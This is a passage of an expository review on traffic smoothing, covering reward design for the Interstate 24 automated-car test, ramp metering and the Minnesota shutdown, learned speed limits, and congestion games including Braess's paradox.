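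### A reward for one car's fuel

The policy for the road test went through five versions, and most of the changes concerned the reward. Jang and colleagues report what each version did in simulation:

| Version | Whose fuel use the reward counted | Main other penalties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car's own | Hard acceleration and braking | Crashes and very large gaps |
| 2 | The car's own | Also gaps outside a set range | Crashes and large gaps continued; most policies worsened fuel economy |
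| 3 | The car's and its 24 followers' | As in version 2 | No crashes; miles per gallon up 20% for the whole group and 27% for the car |
| 4 | The car's and its 24 followers' | Also a small penalty that grew with the gap | Reasonable gaps; up 23% for the group and 27% for the car |
| 5, used on the road | The car's and its 24 followers' | Hard acceleration, gaps outside the range, departures from a recommended speed | Reasonable gaps; up 23% for the group |

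The first two versions failed because of what their reward measured. An engine burns little fuel per second when the car stands still, so a car keeps that measure lowest by stopping. Some simulated cars crashed because crashing ended the penalties. Others stayed far behind the car ahead, which let them coast through the waves but forced everyone behind to travel at their pace. In version 2, even the policies that saved fuel for their own car did not reduce the total fuel consumption of traffic.

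For example, suppose a policy cuts its own car's fuel use by 10% but makes each of 24 followers burn 1% more. Together, the followers burn more than twice as much extra fuel as the car saves. A reward based on the car's own fuel would rise, but one based on the whole group's fuel would fall. In version 3, followers made up 24 of the 25 cars in the fuel term, so the policy could no longer score well by saving its own car's fuel while increasing theirs.

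Comparing versions 2 and 3 does not isolate the effect of changing the reward, because the team also gave the policy a longer time horizon and added the earlier speeds of the car ahead to its inputs. The version 3 policy kept the largest gap the simulator allowed, so the team penalized larger gaps in version 4.

A policy can reduce fuel use across all cars by slowing everyone down. Jang and colleagues trained a network for congested traffic, then tested it on a recording of free-flowing traffic with 4% of cars controlled. Fuel use fell by 25% to 29%, but average speed fell by 28% to 34%. Judged by fuel use alone, the network looks successful, but drivers would have hated the slowdown. To fix this, the team used that network only below 60 miles an hour and trained another for higher speeds.

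### The 100-car test on Interstate 24

The road test took place in November 2022 as part of CIRCLES, a joint project of four American universities. Nearly all of the roughly 100 cars were Nissan Rogues with the learned policy. They were ordinary cars with a small computer added, and a human driver steered.

The policy adjusted two settings on the car's own adaptive cruise control, rather than controlling the accelerator and brakes directly. These were the maximum speed and the following gap, which could be about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds. The policy did not receive the distance to the car ahead, only a signal indicating whether there was a car within about 80 metres. These restrictions limited what the policy could do, but they let the team use nearly 100 cars instead of a few and left the manufacturer's safety functions in place.

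The cars did not communicate with each other. Each received a recommended speed from a central server called the speed planner. The planner used average traffic speeds from a commercial data service, which typically covered stretches of road about half a mile long and arrived about three minutes late. It smoothed these into a continuous profile so that a car could start slowing gently before it reached a jam. The data were too delayed and coarse to show individual waves, so the policy had to combine the recommendation with what its own car was doing. In Lichtlé and colleagues' simulations, removing the planner reduced the best result at 4% from 20% to 17%, which suggests that most of the benefit came from local driving.

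The final simulations before the road test, again with 4% of cars controlled, covered two kinds of congestion. In a bottleneck, the version chosen for that test cut fuel use by about 3% and raised throughput by 15%. In traffic with a strong wave, it cut fuel use by 18% to 23% and raised throughput by 2% to 3%, while average speed fell by about 2%. Each scenario used a single recording.

On Monday of the test week, more than 80 cars drove with ordinary cruise control. On Tuesday, bad weather kept all but a few experimental cars off the road. The learned policy ran on more than 80 cars on Wednesday and Thursday, but the planner's server went offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday and responded slowly or not at all on Thursday. Friday was the only day when 100 cars ran the policy with no reported faults.

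### What the road test measured

A roadside camera system recorded around 600,000 vehicle trajectories each morning along about four miles of the motorway. The researchers could estimate how much fuel these vehicles used, but could not know how much they would have used without the controlled cars. Traffic varied too much from day to day for a simple comparison of days, so Jang and colleagues compared vehicles close behind a controlled car with vehicles further back.

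The team pooled data from 7 to 9 a.m. on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. Speeds varied less and vehicles burned less fuel per second close behind a controlled car, and both measures rose steadily with distance from it. In Friday's slow traffic, the scatter of speeds and accelerations was 29% smaller within 300 metres of a controlled car than between 300 and 600 metres away.

A calming effect would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. Average speed was also lower close behind the controlled cars. Slower cars tend to burn less fuel per second even if they burn no less per mile, so part of the fuel result may reflect the lower speed. Jang and colleagues attribute the lower speed to the gaps the controlled cars opened. But slow traffic also packs cars closer together, so measurements near a controlled car will come disproportionately from congested stretches. Randomly assigning control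 to times or places would have helped to separate these explanations, but the team did not do this.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports a more direct comparison from the same test, using one additional car that followed hand-written rules. During Wednesday's rush hour, the variance of speed among vehicles in the 1.4 kilometres behind this car was 50% lower than among the vehicles in front of it, which drove the same road on the same morning but could not have benefited from the controlled car. The effect was strongest in the first 200 to 400 metres behind the car, and oscillations reappeared after about 600 metres. However, the evidence comes from one car on one morning, and its controller was not a learned policy.

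If a congested lane held 40 cars per kilometre, that 600 metres would contain 24 of them, so one controlled car in about 25 could keep the lane's traffic smooth. Hayat and colleagues expected controlled cars to make up only 1% to 3% of traffic. At 2%, they would be an average of 50 cars, or 1.25 kilometres, apart, and most of one car's effect would have faded before the next one arrived. If the learned policy's effect fades at a similar rate, the road test was closer to 100 separate trials of one car than to a trial of copies working together. Only simulations have shown a benefit from one copy to the next.

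Published accounts of the test differ in confidence. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* project summary says that about 5% of vehicles were controlled and that the experiment demonstrated lower fuel use for all vehicles. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say only that the trends suggest a smoothing effect. The more cautious account fits the data better. The best-supported conclusion is that a learned policy can run on about 100 ordinary cars in rush-hour traffic, and that the vehicles behind them drove somewhat more steadily.

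### When self-interested cars help other drivers

In *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) describe a case in which a selfish reward did not harm other traffic, unlike in the early versions of the Interstate 24 policy. They simulated a three-lane ring road 1,000 metres long and gave automated cars a learned policy for changing lanes. Each car's reward increased with its own speed and included a small penalty for every lane change. It had no term for the speed of other vehicles or traffic flow.

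Chen and colleagues trained the policy at four traffic densities, with automated cars making up 25%, 50% or 75% of vehicles, and compared it with a standard rule for changing lanes. Maximum flow rose by 90 vehicles per hour per lane at the 25% share, 130 at 50% and 98 at 75%. They call this outcome collective rationality, meaning that drivers who pursue their own interests reach an arrangement that benefits everyone.

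The gain came from the cars sorting themselves by type. Automated cars changed lanes less often than under the standard rule, gathered in their preferred lanes and formed groups. Human-driven cars changed lanes more often and moved into the remaining space. Sorting saves road space under the minimum headways that Chen and colleagues assumed. An automated car keeps at least 1 second behind another automated car and 1.25 seconds behind a human-driven one, while a human driver keeps at least 1.5 seconds behind either. With equal numbers of each, the average minimum headway is 1.375 seconds if the two kinds alternate in a lane and close to 1.25 seconds if they travel in separate groups, so grouping lets the same road carry more cars.

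The result therefore depends on headways that the researchers assumed because they lacked data on current automated cars. At low speed, the automated cars in Lyu and colleagues' recordings kept longer gaps than people did, and grouping cars like those could make stop-and-go waves worse.

The claim that everyone benefits also depends on ignoring small losses of speed. Chen and colleagues counted a kind of vehicle as no worse off if its average speed fell by no more than 4%, or about 1.5 miles an hour. A 1% tolerance was enough for human-driven cars, so the larger losses fell on the automated cars, even though these were meant to act in their own interest. In a theoretical model the researchers fitted to the results, human drivers received about 65% of the benefit.

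Chen and colleagues penalized lane changes partly because they disturb surrounding traffic, so the reward was not entirely selfish. They identify the resulting drop in lane changes as one source of the improvement. They also left out fully congested traffic, where their theory predicts little room for a shared gain. Every automated car used the same network, but the Intelligent Driver Model controlled each car's speed and following distance, so the policy could not learn the huge gaps that appeared in the early fuel-saving versions.

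Those restrictions help explain why selfish rewards had such different results in the two projects. On Chen's ring, a car could gain speed mainly by finding a suitable lane and staying in it, which also left more room for others. In the Interstate 24 simulator, cars learned to save fuel by holding up the cars behind them, until the designers added the following cars' fuel use to the reward.

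## Bottlenecks, ramp meters and fleets that regulate inflow

Just upstream of a bottleneck, a car that holds up the vehicles behind it can improve traffic, although it usually makes traffic worse elsewhere. A bottleneck is a place that can carry fewer cars than the road leading into it, such as a lane closure, a bridge or a busy on-ramp. Once a queue forms there, fewer cars get out per hour than before. Traffic engineers call this the capacity drop.

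### Why holding cars back can let more through

The drop is easy to produce in simulation. *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL* (Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues, 2020) models a simplified version of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, where four lanes merge into two and then into one. With only human drivers, traffic flowed freely as long as fewer than 2,300 cars an hour arrived. Above 2,500 it nearly always jammed, and the outflow fell to about 1,550. The jam cleared only if the inflow stayed low for a long time.

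Drops on real roads are usually smaller. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) reports that the outflow from a moving jam can be 25% to 30% below the road's capacity, though perhaps only when traffic flows freely on both sides of the jam. The usual explanation is that drivers accelerating out of a queue leave longer gaps than they kept at speed. Cars that force their way in at a merge also make others brake, which leaves gaps that nobody fills.

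Suppose a bottleneck carries 2,000 cars an hour in free-flowing traffic and 1,700 once a queue has formed. Cars arrive at a rate of 2,100 an hour for one hour and 1,200 an hour after that. Without control, the queue reaches 400 cars and takes another 48 minutes to clear, for a total delay of 360 vehicle-hours. If a signal upstream admits 2,000 cars an hour, the bottleneck never jams. At the end of the first hour, 100 cars are waiting at the signal. They clear in under eight minutes, and the total delay is 56 vehicle-hours.

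The saving comes entirely from avoiding the capacity drop. If the bottleneck still carried 2,000 cars an hour even when a queue had formed, the signal would only move the queue upstream, and the total delay would be 56 vehicle-hours with or without the signal.

### How a fleet's headway and merging rules set capacity

A lane's hourly capacity is 3,600 seconds divided by the average time headway. At one car every 1.5 seconds, a lane carries 2,400 cars an hour, and at one every 2 seconds, it carries 1,800. A developer who changes the headway setting across a fleet therefore changes the capacity of every bottleneck the fleet uses.

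The capacity drop makes the effect abrupt. Suppose that human drivers keep a headway of 1.5 seconds, the fleet keeps 2 seconds, and 2,000 cars an hour arrive. No queue forms until the fleet makes up 60% of traffic, when the average headway reaches 1.8 seconds and the lane can carry exactly 2,000 cars an hour. Slightly above that share, a queue forms, and a 15% capacity drop would then cut the outflow to 1,700 cars an hour. The delay curve D(π, p) therefore climbs steeply from 60%.

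A driving policy's merging rule also affects how many cars can join a motorway. If 1,200 cars an hour pass an on-ramp at random intervals in the adjacent lane, about 316 of the gaps between them last at least 4 seconds, and about 162 last at least 6 seconds. If each gap admits one car, requiring 6 seconds instead of 4 roughly halves the number that can join. Human drivers behind a car using the 6-second rule have to wait as well, even if they would have taken a shorter gap.

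### How a ramp meter responds to the road

A ramp meter is a traffic light on an on-ramp that releases cars one or two at a time. Many meters adjust their rate with a rule called ALINEA, which Papageorgiou and colleagues published in 1991:

new rate = old rate + K × (target occupancy − measured occupancy)

Occupancy is the percentage of time a vehicle is above a detector in the road, here just downstream of the ramp. It rises with density, and engineers set the target near the level where queues start to form. K determines how strongly the meter reacts.

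With K = 70 vehicles an hour per percentage point, a target of 18% and a measurement of 22%, the rate changes by 70 × (18 − 22) = −280 vehicles an hour. A meter that was releasing 900 vehicles an hour, or one every 4 seconds, now releases 620, or one every 5.8 seconds. If the next measurement is 19%, the rate falls by another 70, and it keeps changing until the measurement matches the target.

The rule needs no forecast of demand, but it does need the right target, and a fleet could change that target. At 90 kilometres an hour, a lane is full at about 27 cars per kilometre if headways are 1.5 seconds, but at 20 if they are 2 seconds. Meters tuned for the shorter headway would admit too many cars if a cautious fleet lengthened it. Engineers would then have to retune the meters, even if every car in the fleet drove faultlessly.

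### The Minnesota shutdown

By 2000, Minnesota had about 430 ramp meters on about 210 miles of motorway around Minneapolis and St Paul. Some drivers doubted that the meters helped, and a state law passed that year led to a trial in which engineers turned them all off. Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) is the official study of the trial.

The researchers collected data with the meters on from 11 September to 15 October, and with the meters off from 16 October to 17 November. They concentrated on four corridors chosen to represent the wider network. There they drove instrumented cars at the typical speed of traffic, counted vehicles and timed the waits on ramps. Cambridge Systematics reports these averages for a corridor in the peak period:

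| Measure | Meters on | Meters off |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway travel time | 10.8 minutes | 13.2 minutes |
| Typical spread of travel times (standard deviation) | 2.1 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| Motorway speed | 53.5 mph | 46.1 mph |
| Vehicles on the motorway | 14,442 | 13,168 |
| Time spent on the ramp | 2.6 minutes | 0.3 minutes |

Motorway trips took 22% longer without the meters. In the busiest conditions, throughput, measured in miles driven by all vehicles, fell by 14%. A capacity drop would cause such a fall, but some of it came from drivers who set off earlier or later to avoid the congestion.

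During the shutdown, peak-period crashes on metered motorways rose from 261 to 476. Crashes normally rise in autumn as the days shorten and the weather worsens, but the total was 26% above the 377 implied by the pattern of the previous two years. Collisions between cars side by side tripled, which is consistent with ramp meters no longer spacing out merging traffic.

Metering saved little travel time on average once waits on the ramps were included. In a typical corridor and peak period, it saved drivers about 590 hours on the motorway but added about 516 hours on the ramps. Over the whole network, Cambridge Systematics estimated a saving of only 25,121 hours a year, worth $247,000 out of a total annual benefit of $40 million. Much larger benefits came from more predictable travel times ($25.4 million) and avoided crashes ($18.2 million). Cambridge Systematics also estimated that metering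 increased fuel use by 5.5 million gallons a year, although its method ignored the fuel that smoother driving saves.

The figure for predictability is debatable because it counts a wider spread of travel times as extra delay. Without that figure, the benefit would be about $14.6 million a year, more than five times the meters' annual cost of $2.6 million. If the avoided crashes were also excluded, the benefit would be less than the cost. The case for metering in Minnesota therefore depends heavily on the crash estimate, which is based on one month without meters and a seasonal correction from two earlier autumns. The travel times have no seasonal correction, so worse weather may explain part of the slowdown.

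Metering also moved delay from some drivers to others. Only 54% of peak travellers in the test corridors regularly met a working meter, and the others got a faster motorway without the wait. Long trips gained more than short ones, a result also reported in *Ramp meters on trial* (Levinson and Zhang, 2006). An earlier paper with the same title, *Ramp Meters on Trial*, found that metering on Route 169 helped drivers who went more than three exits and hurt the rest. During the shutdown, drivers on I-494 mostly thought their trips had become longer, while those on I-35W thought theirs had become shorter.

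After drivers experienced the shutdown, support for restoring the old system unchanged fell from about 20% to 10%, while support for modifying it rose from about 60% to 70%. The state turned the meters back on in December with shorter waits and later limited waits to four minutes, according to Streets.mn's *Ramp Meter at I-35W* (2014). The shorter waits may have slowed the motorways. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002) reports that travel times on the test corridors rose by 5% to 10% between 2000 and 2001. Over the same period, the share of commuters who wanted a complete shutdown fell from 21% to about 14%.

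### Automated cars as moving meters

Vinitsky and colleagues asked whether automated cars could meter a bottleneck without a traffic light. An automated car that pauses at the entrance holds back the human drivers behind it in its lane until it moves off.

The team trained one neural network and put a copy in every automated car, between about 20 and 200 of them at a time. Each copy controlled only its own car's acceleration on the approach to the bottleneck. All received the same reward, the number of vehicles that had just left the bottleneck. With 3,500 cars an hour arriving, the best-informed version produced these outflows:

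| Share of automated cars | Outflow per hour | Gain over human drivers alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 1,550 | – |
| 5% | 1,817 | 17% |
| 10% | 1,888 | 22% |
| 20% | 1,980 | 28% |
| 40% | 2,034 | 31% |

When 40% of cars were automated, they matched a traffic light that used a version of ALINEA. They also did better than a hand-written version of ALINEA for cars, in which each automated car calculated how long to wait. The policy with the most information used the number and speed of vehicles in the bottleneck, which would require roadside sensors. When 10% of cars were automated, a version that relied on each car's own sensors let through about 100 fewer cars an hour, but still far more than got through with human drivers alone.

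Automating the first 5% of cars produced more than half of the improvement, but the right behaviour depended on the share of cars that were automated. At 10%, an average of nine human drivers follow each automated car, so each release sends about ten vehicles into the bottleneck. At 20%, a release sends about five, and two automated cars can go at once. A policy trained at 10% therefore waited too long when Vinitsky and colleagues ran it at 40%, and the outflow was much lower than with one trained at 40%. They then varied the share at random during training, and the resulting policy let through about 1,850 cars an hour at every share. This loses some of the gain at 40%, but the operator doesn't need to know the share.

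The shared reward was flawed because cars stopped receiving it when they left the road. The researchers illustrate the problem with two cars at the entrance. If both go, they get in each other's way and each earns 1. If only one goes, traffic flows well, but that car earns nothing and the one that waited earns 2. If neither goes, both earn nothing. Waiting never earns a car less than going, whatever the other does, so both may learn to wait forever. To remove this incentive, the team sent cars that left the bottleneck back to the start of the road during training, and tested the policy without this loop.

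The results depend on the assumption that nobody changes lanes. When the team allowed lane changes, human drivers moved into whichever lane was advancing, and much of the gain disappeared at low shares of automated cars. The loss was smaller at high shares, where another automated car soon reached the front of the lane. The simulator may exaggerate the problem because its cars change lanes instantly. However, training with lane changes allowed did not produce strong results either. The team suggests painting lines that forbid lane changes near the bottleneck.

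Training was also unstable in many runs at the 40% share, and the team kept the best of 35. No one has shown that human drivers would tolerate a robotaxi that stops at the entrance to a bridge for a reason they can't see.

A reward for total outflow can also produce unfair solutions. In an earlier bottleneck experiment that Vinitsky describes, one learned controller blocked a lane. This reduced conflicts at the merge and let more cars through, but left the drivers in that lane much worse off.

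### Learned speed limits on Interstate 24

Variable speed limits can also regulate inflow. If signs slow the traffic approaching a moving jam, fewer cars reach the back of the jam for a while, and it shrinks as cars keep leaving the front. Dutch engineers tried this on 14 kilometres of the A12 motorway with a hand-designed algorithm, which cleared nearly 80% of the jams it acted on. But as He and colleagues point out, the algorithm often switched on for the wrong kind of jam, and the lower limits sometimes set off new waves.

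A learned policy has set speed limits on Interstate 24 near Nashville, the road used for the 100-car test, since 8 March 2024. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*. Copies of one neural network control 67 sets of signs along 17 miles of motorway, about half a mile apart in each direction. Every 30 seconds, each copy reads the traffic speed and occupancy near its own signs and near the next signs upstream. It also receives the limit just set by the next copy downstream, then sets its own between 30 and 70 miles an hour.

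The team trained the policy in simulation with only eight sets of signs and assumed that 5% of drivers would obey them. The reward favoured high limits in free-flowing traffic, low limits in congestion, and a gradual slowdown before a queue.

Fixed rules then constrain the speed limits the policy can display. One stops it from lowering the limit by more than 10 miles an hour between consecutive signs. Others cap the limit at the legal maximum, remove isolated jumps in the sequence, and keep the limit close to the speed of traffic.

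At signs with a 70-mile-an-hour maximum, these rules left about 98% of the policy's choices unchanged over the whole day, including long quiet periods. During the eastbound rush hour, the rules overrode 13.5% of choices. The legal cap also often overrode choices at six sets of signs in each direction that have lower maximum limits. These sites did not match the team's assumption, when it trained identical copies of the policy, that all sites were alike.

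The rule about matching actual speeds also restricts how much the system can improve traffic flow. Road operators wanted limits that drivers would understand, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out more ambitious ways of dissolving waves. The signs therefore mainly warn drivers of slow traffic ahead, and the evaluation covers warnings and crashes rather than delay.

On 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, the learned policy correctly warned of traffic slower than 30 miles an hour 88.6% of the time. The team also ran the rule that the policy had replaced on the same data, without letting it control the signs, and found that it would have warned correctly 74.4% of the time. False warnings were equally rare for both, at under 2%. The learned policy reacted to unexpected congestion in less than a minute on average, compared with just over two minutes for the old rule.

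The evidence on crashes is weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared the year before the variable signs came into use in June 2023 with the year after. At times and places where the signs showed a reduced limit, or would have shown one the year before, crashes fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month. At other times and places, they rose from 23.6 to 26.5. The total barely changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, although traffic grew by 6.6%. The paper's abstract reports a 26% reduction in the crash rate, a figure that appears to come from adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise.

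Secondary crashes, which happen in the congestion caused by an earlier crash, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. Better warnings should produce this kind of drop. But the learned policy ran for only about the last three and a half months of that year, and the old rule ran for most of the rest. The crash figures are therefore some evidence about the effect of variable speed limits on this road, but very little about the benefit of using a learned policy to set them.

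### Testing a fleet at a bottleneck

Ramp meters, moving meters and speed-limit signs all depend on traffic measurements, such as occupancy at a detector, the number of vehicles in a bottleneck, or the speed of vehicles further ahead. A single-vehicle score S(π) includes none of these. It would penalize an automated car for pausing before a bridge, even if the pause let hundreds more cars cross per hour.

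A suitable test would increase the inflow in small steps and measure the outflow at each step. Vinitsky and colleagues did this from 400 to 3,500 cars an hour in steps of 100, with 20 runs per step. The test should continue after a queue has formed, because a policy that accelerates gently out of the queue can worsen the capacity drop without changing the bottleneck's free-flowing capacity. Testers would also need to repeat it at several penetration rates and with lane changing allowed, since both changed the results in Vinitsky's simulations. Ego2Flow, the benchmark that compares a car's own score with its effect on traffic, includes bottleneck scenarios.

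Testers should measure delay as well as total outflow, and record it separately for each approach and for long and short trips. Total outflow can rise even while one lane stands still or the drivers on one ramp do all the waiting.

They also need sensors that the controller does not use. Zhang and colleagues measured the Interstate 24 policy's rate of correct warnings at 98% using the same roadside radar data that the policy acts on. The rate fell to 88.6% when they used detailed camera data, which captured brief slowdowns that the radar averages had smoothed out.

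## Congestion games and the Braess paradox

Travel times in a city also depend on how drivers spread out across its roads. If a routing system sends each car down the street that is quickest for that car, everyone's trip can take longer than necessary, even if every car drives perfectly.

Game theorists study this problem with congestion games, in which each road's travel time depends on the number of drivers on it and each driver tries to pick the quickest route. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973, but the traffic researcher John Wardrop had already described their two most important outcomes in 1952. In a user equilibrium, no driver can save time by switching routes alone, so all the routes in use between two places take equally long and no unused route is quicker. In the system optimum, the total travel time of all drivers is as low as possible.

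### A shortcut that lengthens every trip

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make the user equilibrium worse for every driver. In the usual textbook version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes x/100 minutes when x drivers use it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are long but wide, and each always takes 45 minutes. In equilibrium, 2,000 drivers take each route, and every trip lasts 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

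The city then opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to use it takes both narrow roads and gets from Start to End in about 40 minutes, so others follow. Even when all 4,000 drivers use the link, each narrow road takes 40 minutes, which is still quicker than a wide road. Every trip now takes 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 85, so nobody switches back.

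The shortcut could still be useful if someone assigned the routes. In the system optimum, 500 drivers take the shortcut and the others split evenly between the two old routes. Each narrow road then carries 2,250 cars and takes 22.5 minutes. The 500 drivers on the shortcut arrive after 45 minutes and the other 3,500 after 67.5 minutes, an average of about 64.7 minutes. If drivers chose for themselves, this pattern would not last, because any of the 3,500 could save 22.5 minutes by switching to the shortcut.

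The price of anarchy is the total travel time at the worst user equilibrium divided by the total at the system optimum. Here it is 80/64.7, or about 1.24.

The shortcut makes every trip slower only when there are between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers. With fewer drivers it makes every trip quicker, and with more nobody uses it. Veitch Lister's *Braess's paradox and generated traffic*, a note by a transport consultancy, finds the same pattern in Braess's original figures. It also warns against confusing the paradox with induced demand, where a new road attracts extra trips. The number of trips in Braess's example is fixed.

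### Why route choices settle, and why they can settle badly

Rosenthal proved that every congestion game has at least one equilibrium. His proof uses a quantity called the potential. For one road, the potential is the sum of the travel times that the cars would find on joining if they joined one at a time. The potential of the network is the sum over all its roads.

When one driver changes route, the potential changes by exactly as much as that driver's travel time, so every switch that saves a driver time lowers the potential. The potential cannot fall forever, because the number of ways to assign drivers to routes is finite. Once no switch can lower it, no driver can save time by switching, and the traffic is in equilibrium.

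But the potential differs from total travel time. When 4,000 cars use a narrow road in Braess's network, they spend a total of 160,000 minutes on it, but the road's potential is only about 80,000, because it counts each car's travel time as if the cars had joined the road one at a time, with the early ones finding it nearly empty. As drivers adopt the shortcut, the network's potential falls from about 220,000 to 160,000, while total travel time rises from 260,000 to 320,000 minutes. The physicist Michael Gastner describes the problem in Scientific American's *Removing Roads and Traffic Lights Speeds Urban Travel*: "selfish drivers optimize a wrong function".

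The difference between the two quantities is the delay that drivers cause each other. A trip's marginal cost is its own travel time plus the delay it adds to all other trips. With everyone on the shortcut, a driver at A who takes the link to B rather than the wide road to End saves 5 minutes but adds a hundredth of a minute to the trips of nearly 4,000 others on the last narrow road, or about 40 minutes in total. In the system optimum, one more car has a marginal cost of 45 minutes on either kind of road. On a wide road this is all the driver's own time, while on a narrow road 22.5 minutes of it is delay to other drivers.

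### The 4/3 bound and its limits

In 1999 Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed the ratio now called the price of anarchy, according to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand* (2019). In 2002 Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved the best-known result about it, that the price of anarchy never exceeds 4/3 if the travel time on every road is a constant plus an amount proportional to its traffic. This holds for any road network, any amount of traffic and any mix of origins and destinations. Braess's network reaches exactly 4/3 with 4,500 drivers, when trips take 90 minutes instead of 67.5. The bound also limits the harm a new road can do, because drivers could in principle ignore the road and travel as before.

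On real roads, travel time rises slowly at first and then steeply. A formula that the US Bureau of Public Roads published in 1964 is still the standard:

travel time = time on an empty road × [1 + 0.15 × (flow/capacity)⁴]

The bound is weaker for such curves. The formulas in the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) give about 1.63 if delay grows with the square of the flow and 1.90 if it grows with the cube. For the fourth power, the bound is about 2.15.

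Roughgarden and Tardos also assumed that every car adds the same delay, that no driver controls more than a tiny share of the traffic, and that the number of trips is fixed. Mixed autonomy violates the first assumption, and a large fleet under one operator violates the second. In their model, the travel time on each road depends only on that road's own flow and rises with it. This leaves out the capacity drop and queues that spill back into other streets, so the bound is of little use for a city that is already jammed.

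Estimates for real cities vary. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) notes that the worst cases usually need finely tuned traffic levels, and cites a study that put an upper limit of between 1.11 and 1.22 on the price of anarchy in Singapore. Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016) estimated a higher figure for eastern Massachusetts in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*. They used minute-by-minute speed records from 2012 to estimate how many cars used each road, where drivers were going and how delay grew with traffic. They then calculated the best possible routes for the same trips. On April evenings the price of anarchy averaged about 1.5 in each of three networks, which would mean that better routing could save a third of all travel time. However, the method assumes that the recorded traffic was in equilibrium. Only the speeds were measured, so any error in the estimated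 trips or delay curves would affect the ratio.

### Has closing a road ever sped up a city?

The Braess paradox, in which opening a road can slow everyone down, implies that closing a road can shorten everyone's trip. The three cases usually cited are in Stuttgart, New York and Seoul.

The Stuttgart story comes from a 1969 book by the mathematician Walter Knödel. The city had invested in new roads, but traffic did not improve until the city closed a section of new road. The usual retellings include no traffic counts or speeds, so this is an anecdote.

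New York closed 42nd Street, a busy crosstown road in Manhattan, for Earth Day in April 1990. *Braess's Paradox* (McKelvey, 1992) reports that many people feared the congestion would spread to other streets, but the jam never developed. *Want less traffic?* (Alvarez) cites a New York Times report from that December that traffic flow improved. But Earth Day fell on a Sunday, and drivers who had heard about the closure could have stayed away. We can't tell from one unusual day whether these factors or a Braess effect explain the result.

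Measurements from Seoul suggest a different mechanism. In 2003 the city began demolishing an elevated expressway to restore the Cheonggyecheon stream beneath it. The road had carried 160,000 cars a day, according to the conservation organisation WWF. Chung, Hwang and Bae (2012), in *The loss of road capacity and self-compliance*, monitored traffic for several years afterwards. Speeds fell at first, while more people took the subway and fewer made trips by road.

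Braess's paradox requires the same trips to become faster on fewer roads, but in Seoul people changed how they travelled, and the city was greatly expanding its rapid bus services. Seoul Solution's *Removal of Overpasses in Seoul to Improve the Cityscape & Transportation Environment*, from the city's policy archive, also credits fewer cars entering the centre and policies that favoured public transport. Hwang, one of the three researchers, had invoked the paradox in Streetsblog NYC's *Seoul's New Heart* (2006) to explain why the number of cars dropped after an earlier tunnel closure. People making fewer car trips would explain that drop better.

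The most systematic search for the paradox used models. Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, built maps of the main roads in parts of Boston, London and New York and calculated both the equilibrium and the optimum for traffic between two points in each. They then removed one road at a time:

| City | Trip | Highest price of anarchy | Roads whose closure shortened trips |
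|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Harvard Square to Boston Common | 1.30 | 6 of 246 |
| London | Borough to Farringdon | 1.24 | 7 of 217 |
| New York | Washington Market Park to Queens Midtown Tunnel | 1.28 | 12 of 319 |

Closing any one of the other roads in Boston either lengthened trips or made no difference. The study used real street maps but hypothetical traffic. In the Boston calculation, 10,000 cars an hour all made the same trip, with no other traffic. Every road had the same speed limit, and delay grew with the tenth power of the flow, much more steeply than in the standard formula. Youn and colleagues acknowledge that a different pair of endpoints could change which roads cause the paradox. They describe the earlier evidence as "an anecdote with only sketchy empirical evidence". Their study shows that real street layouts can produce the paradox under these conditions, but it does not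 identify a street that a city should close.

A road closure in Paris had the opposite of a Braess effect. In September 2016 the city closed 3.3 kilometres of an expressway along the Seine that had carried about 40,000 vehicles a day. Because the expressway ran only eastwards, *Displacing Congestion* (Bou Sleiman, 2024) could compare eastbound roads that took the displaced traffic with similar westbound roads that mostly did not. Average speeds on those eastbound roads fell by 16.5% on the ring road and 17.5% on streets in the centre. This does not contradict the Braess paradox, which occurs only on certain roads at certain traffic levels, but it is a reason to expect that closing a busy road will usually slow the traffic around it.

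### When shorter headways add delay

Many studies assume that automated cars will follow each other more closely than human-driven cars do, so each road can carry more cars. This affects routing in the same way as widening the road, and Braess's argument applies to widening roads as well as building them.

*How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State* (Mehr and Horowitz, 2019) gives an example with three towns. There are 17 units of traffic from A to B, 90 from B to C and 20 from A to C, where a unit might be 100 cars an hour. The roads from A to B and from B to C each take one minute per unit of traffic. Drivers from A to C can go through B or use a direct road, which takes 90 minutes plus one minute per unit. In equilibrium, 1 of the 20 units going from A to C goes through B.

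Suppose all the cars travelling from A to B become automated and need only a quarter of the road space they did before. All other cars stay the same, and everyone still takes the quickest route.

| Trip | Units of traffic | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 17 | 18 | 9.5 |
| B to C | 90 | 91 | 95.25 |
| A to C | 20 | 109 | 104.75 |
| Total (units × minutes) | | 10,676 | 10,829 |

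The road from A to B now has spare capacity, so 5.25 units of the traffic from A to C go through B, up from 1. They join the crowded road from B to C and delay the 90 units already there. Total delay rises by 1.4%, although every car still takes its quickest route and no car needs more space than before. Mehr and Horowitz suggest that A could be a wealthy neighbourhood whose residents get automated cars first. Those residents would save almost half their travel time, and drivers from B to C would have slower trips as a result.

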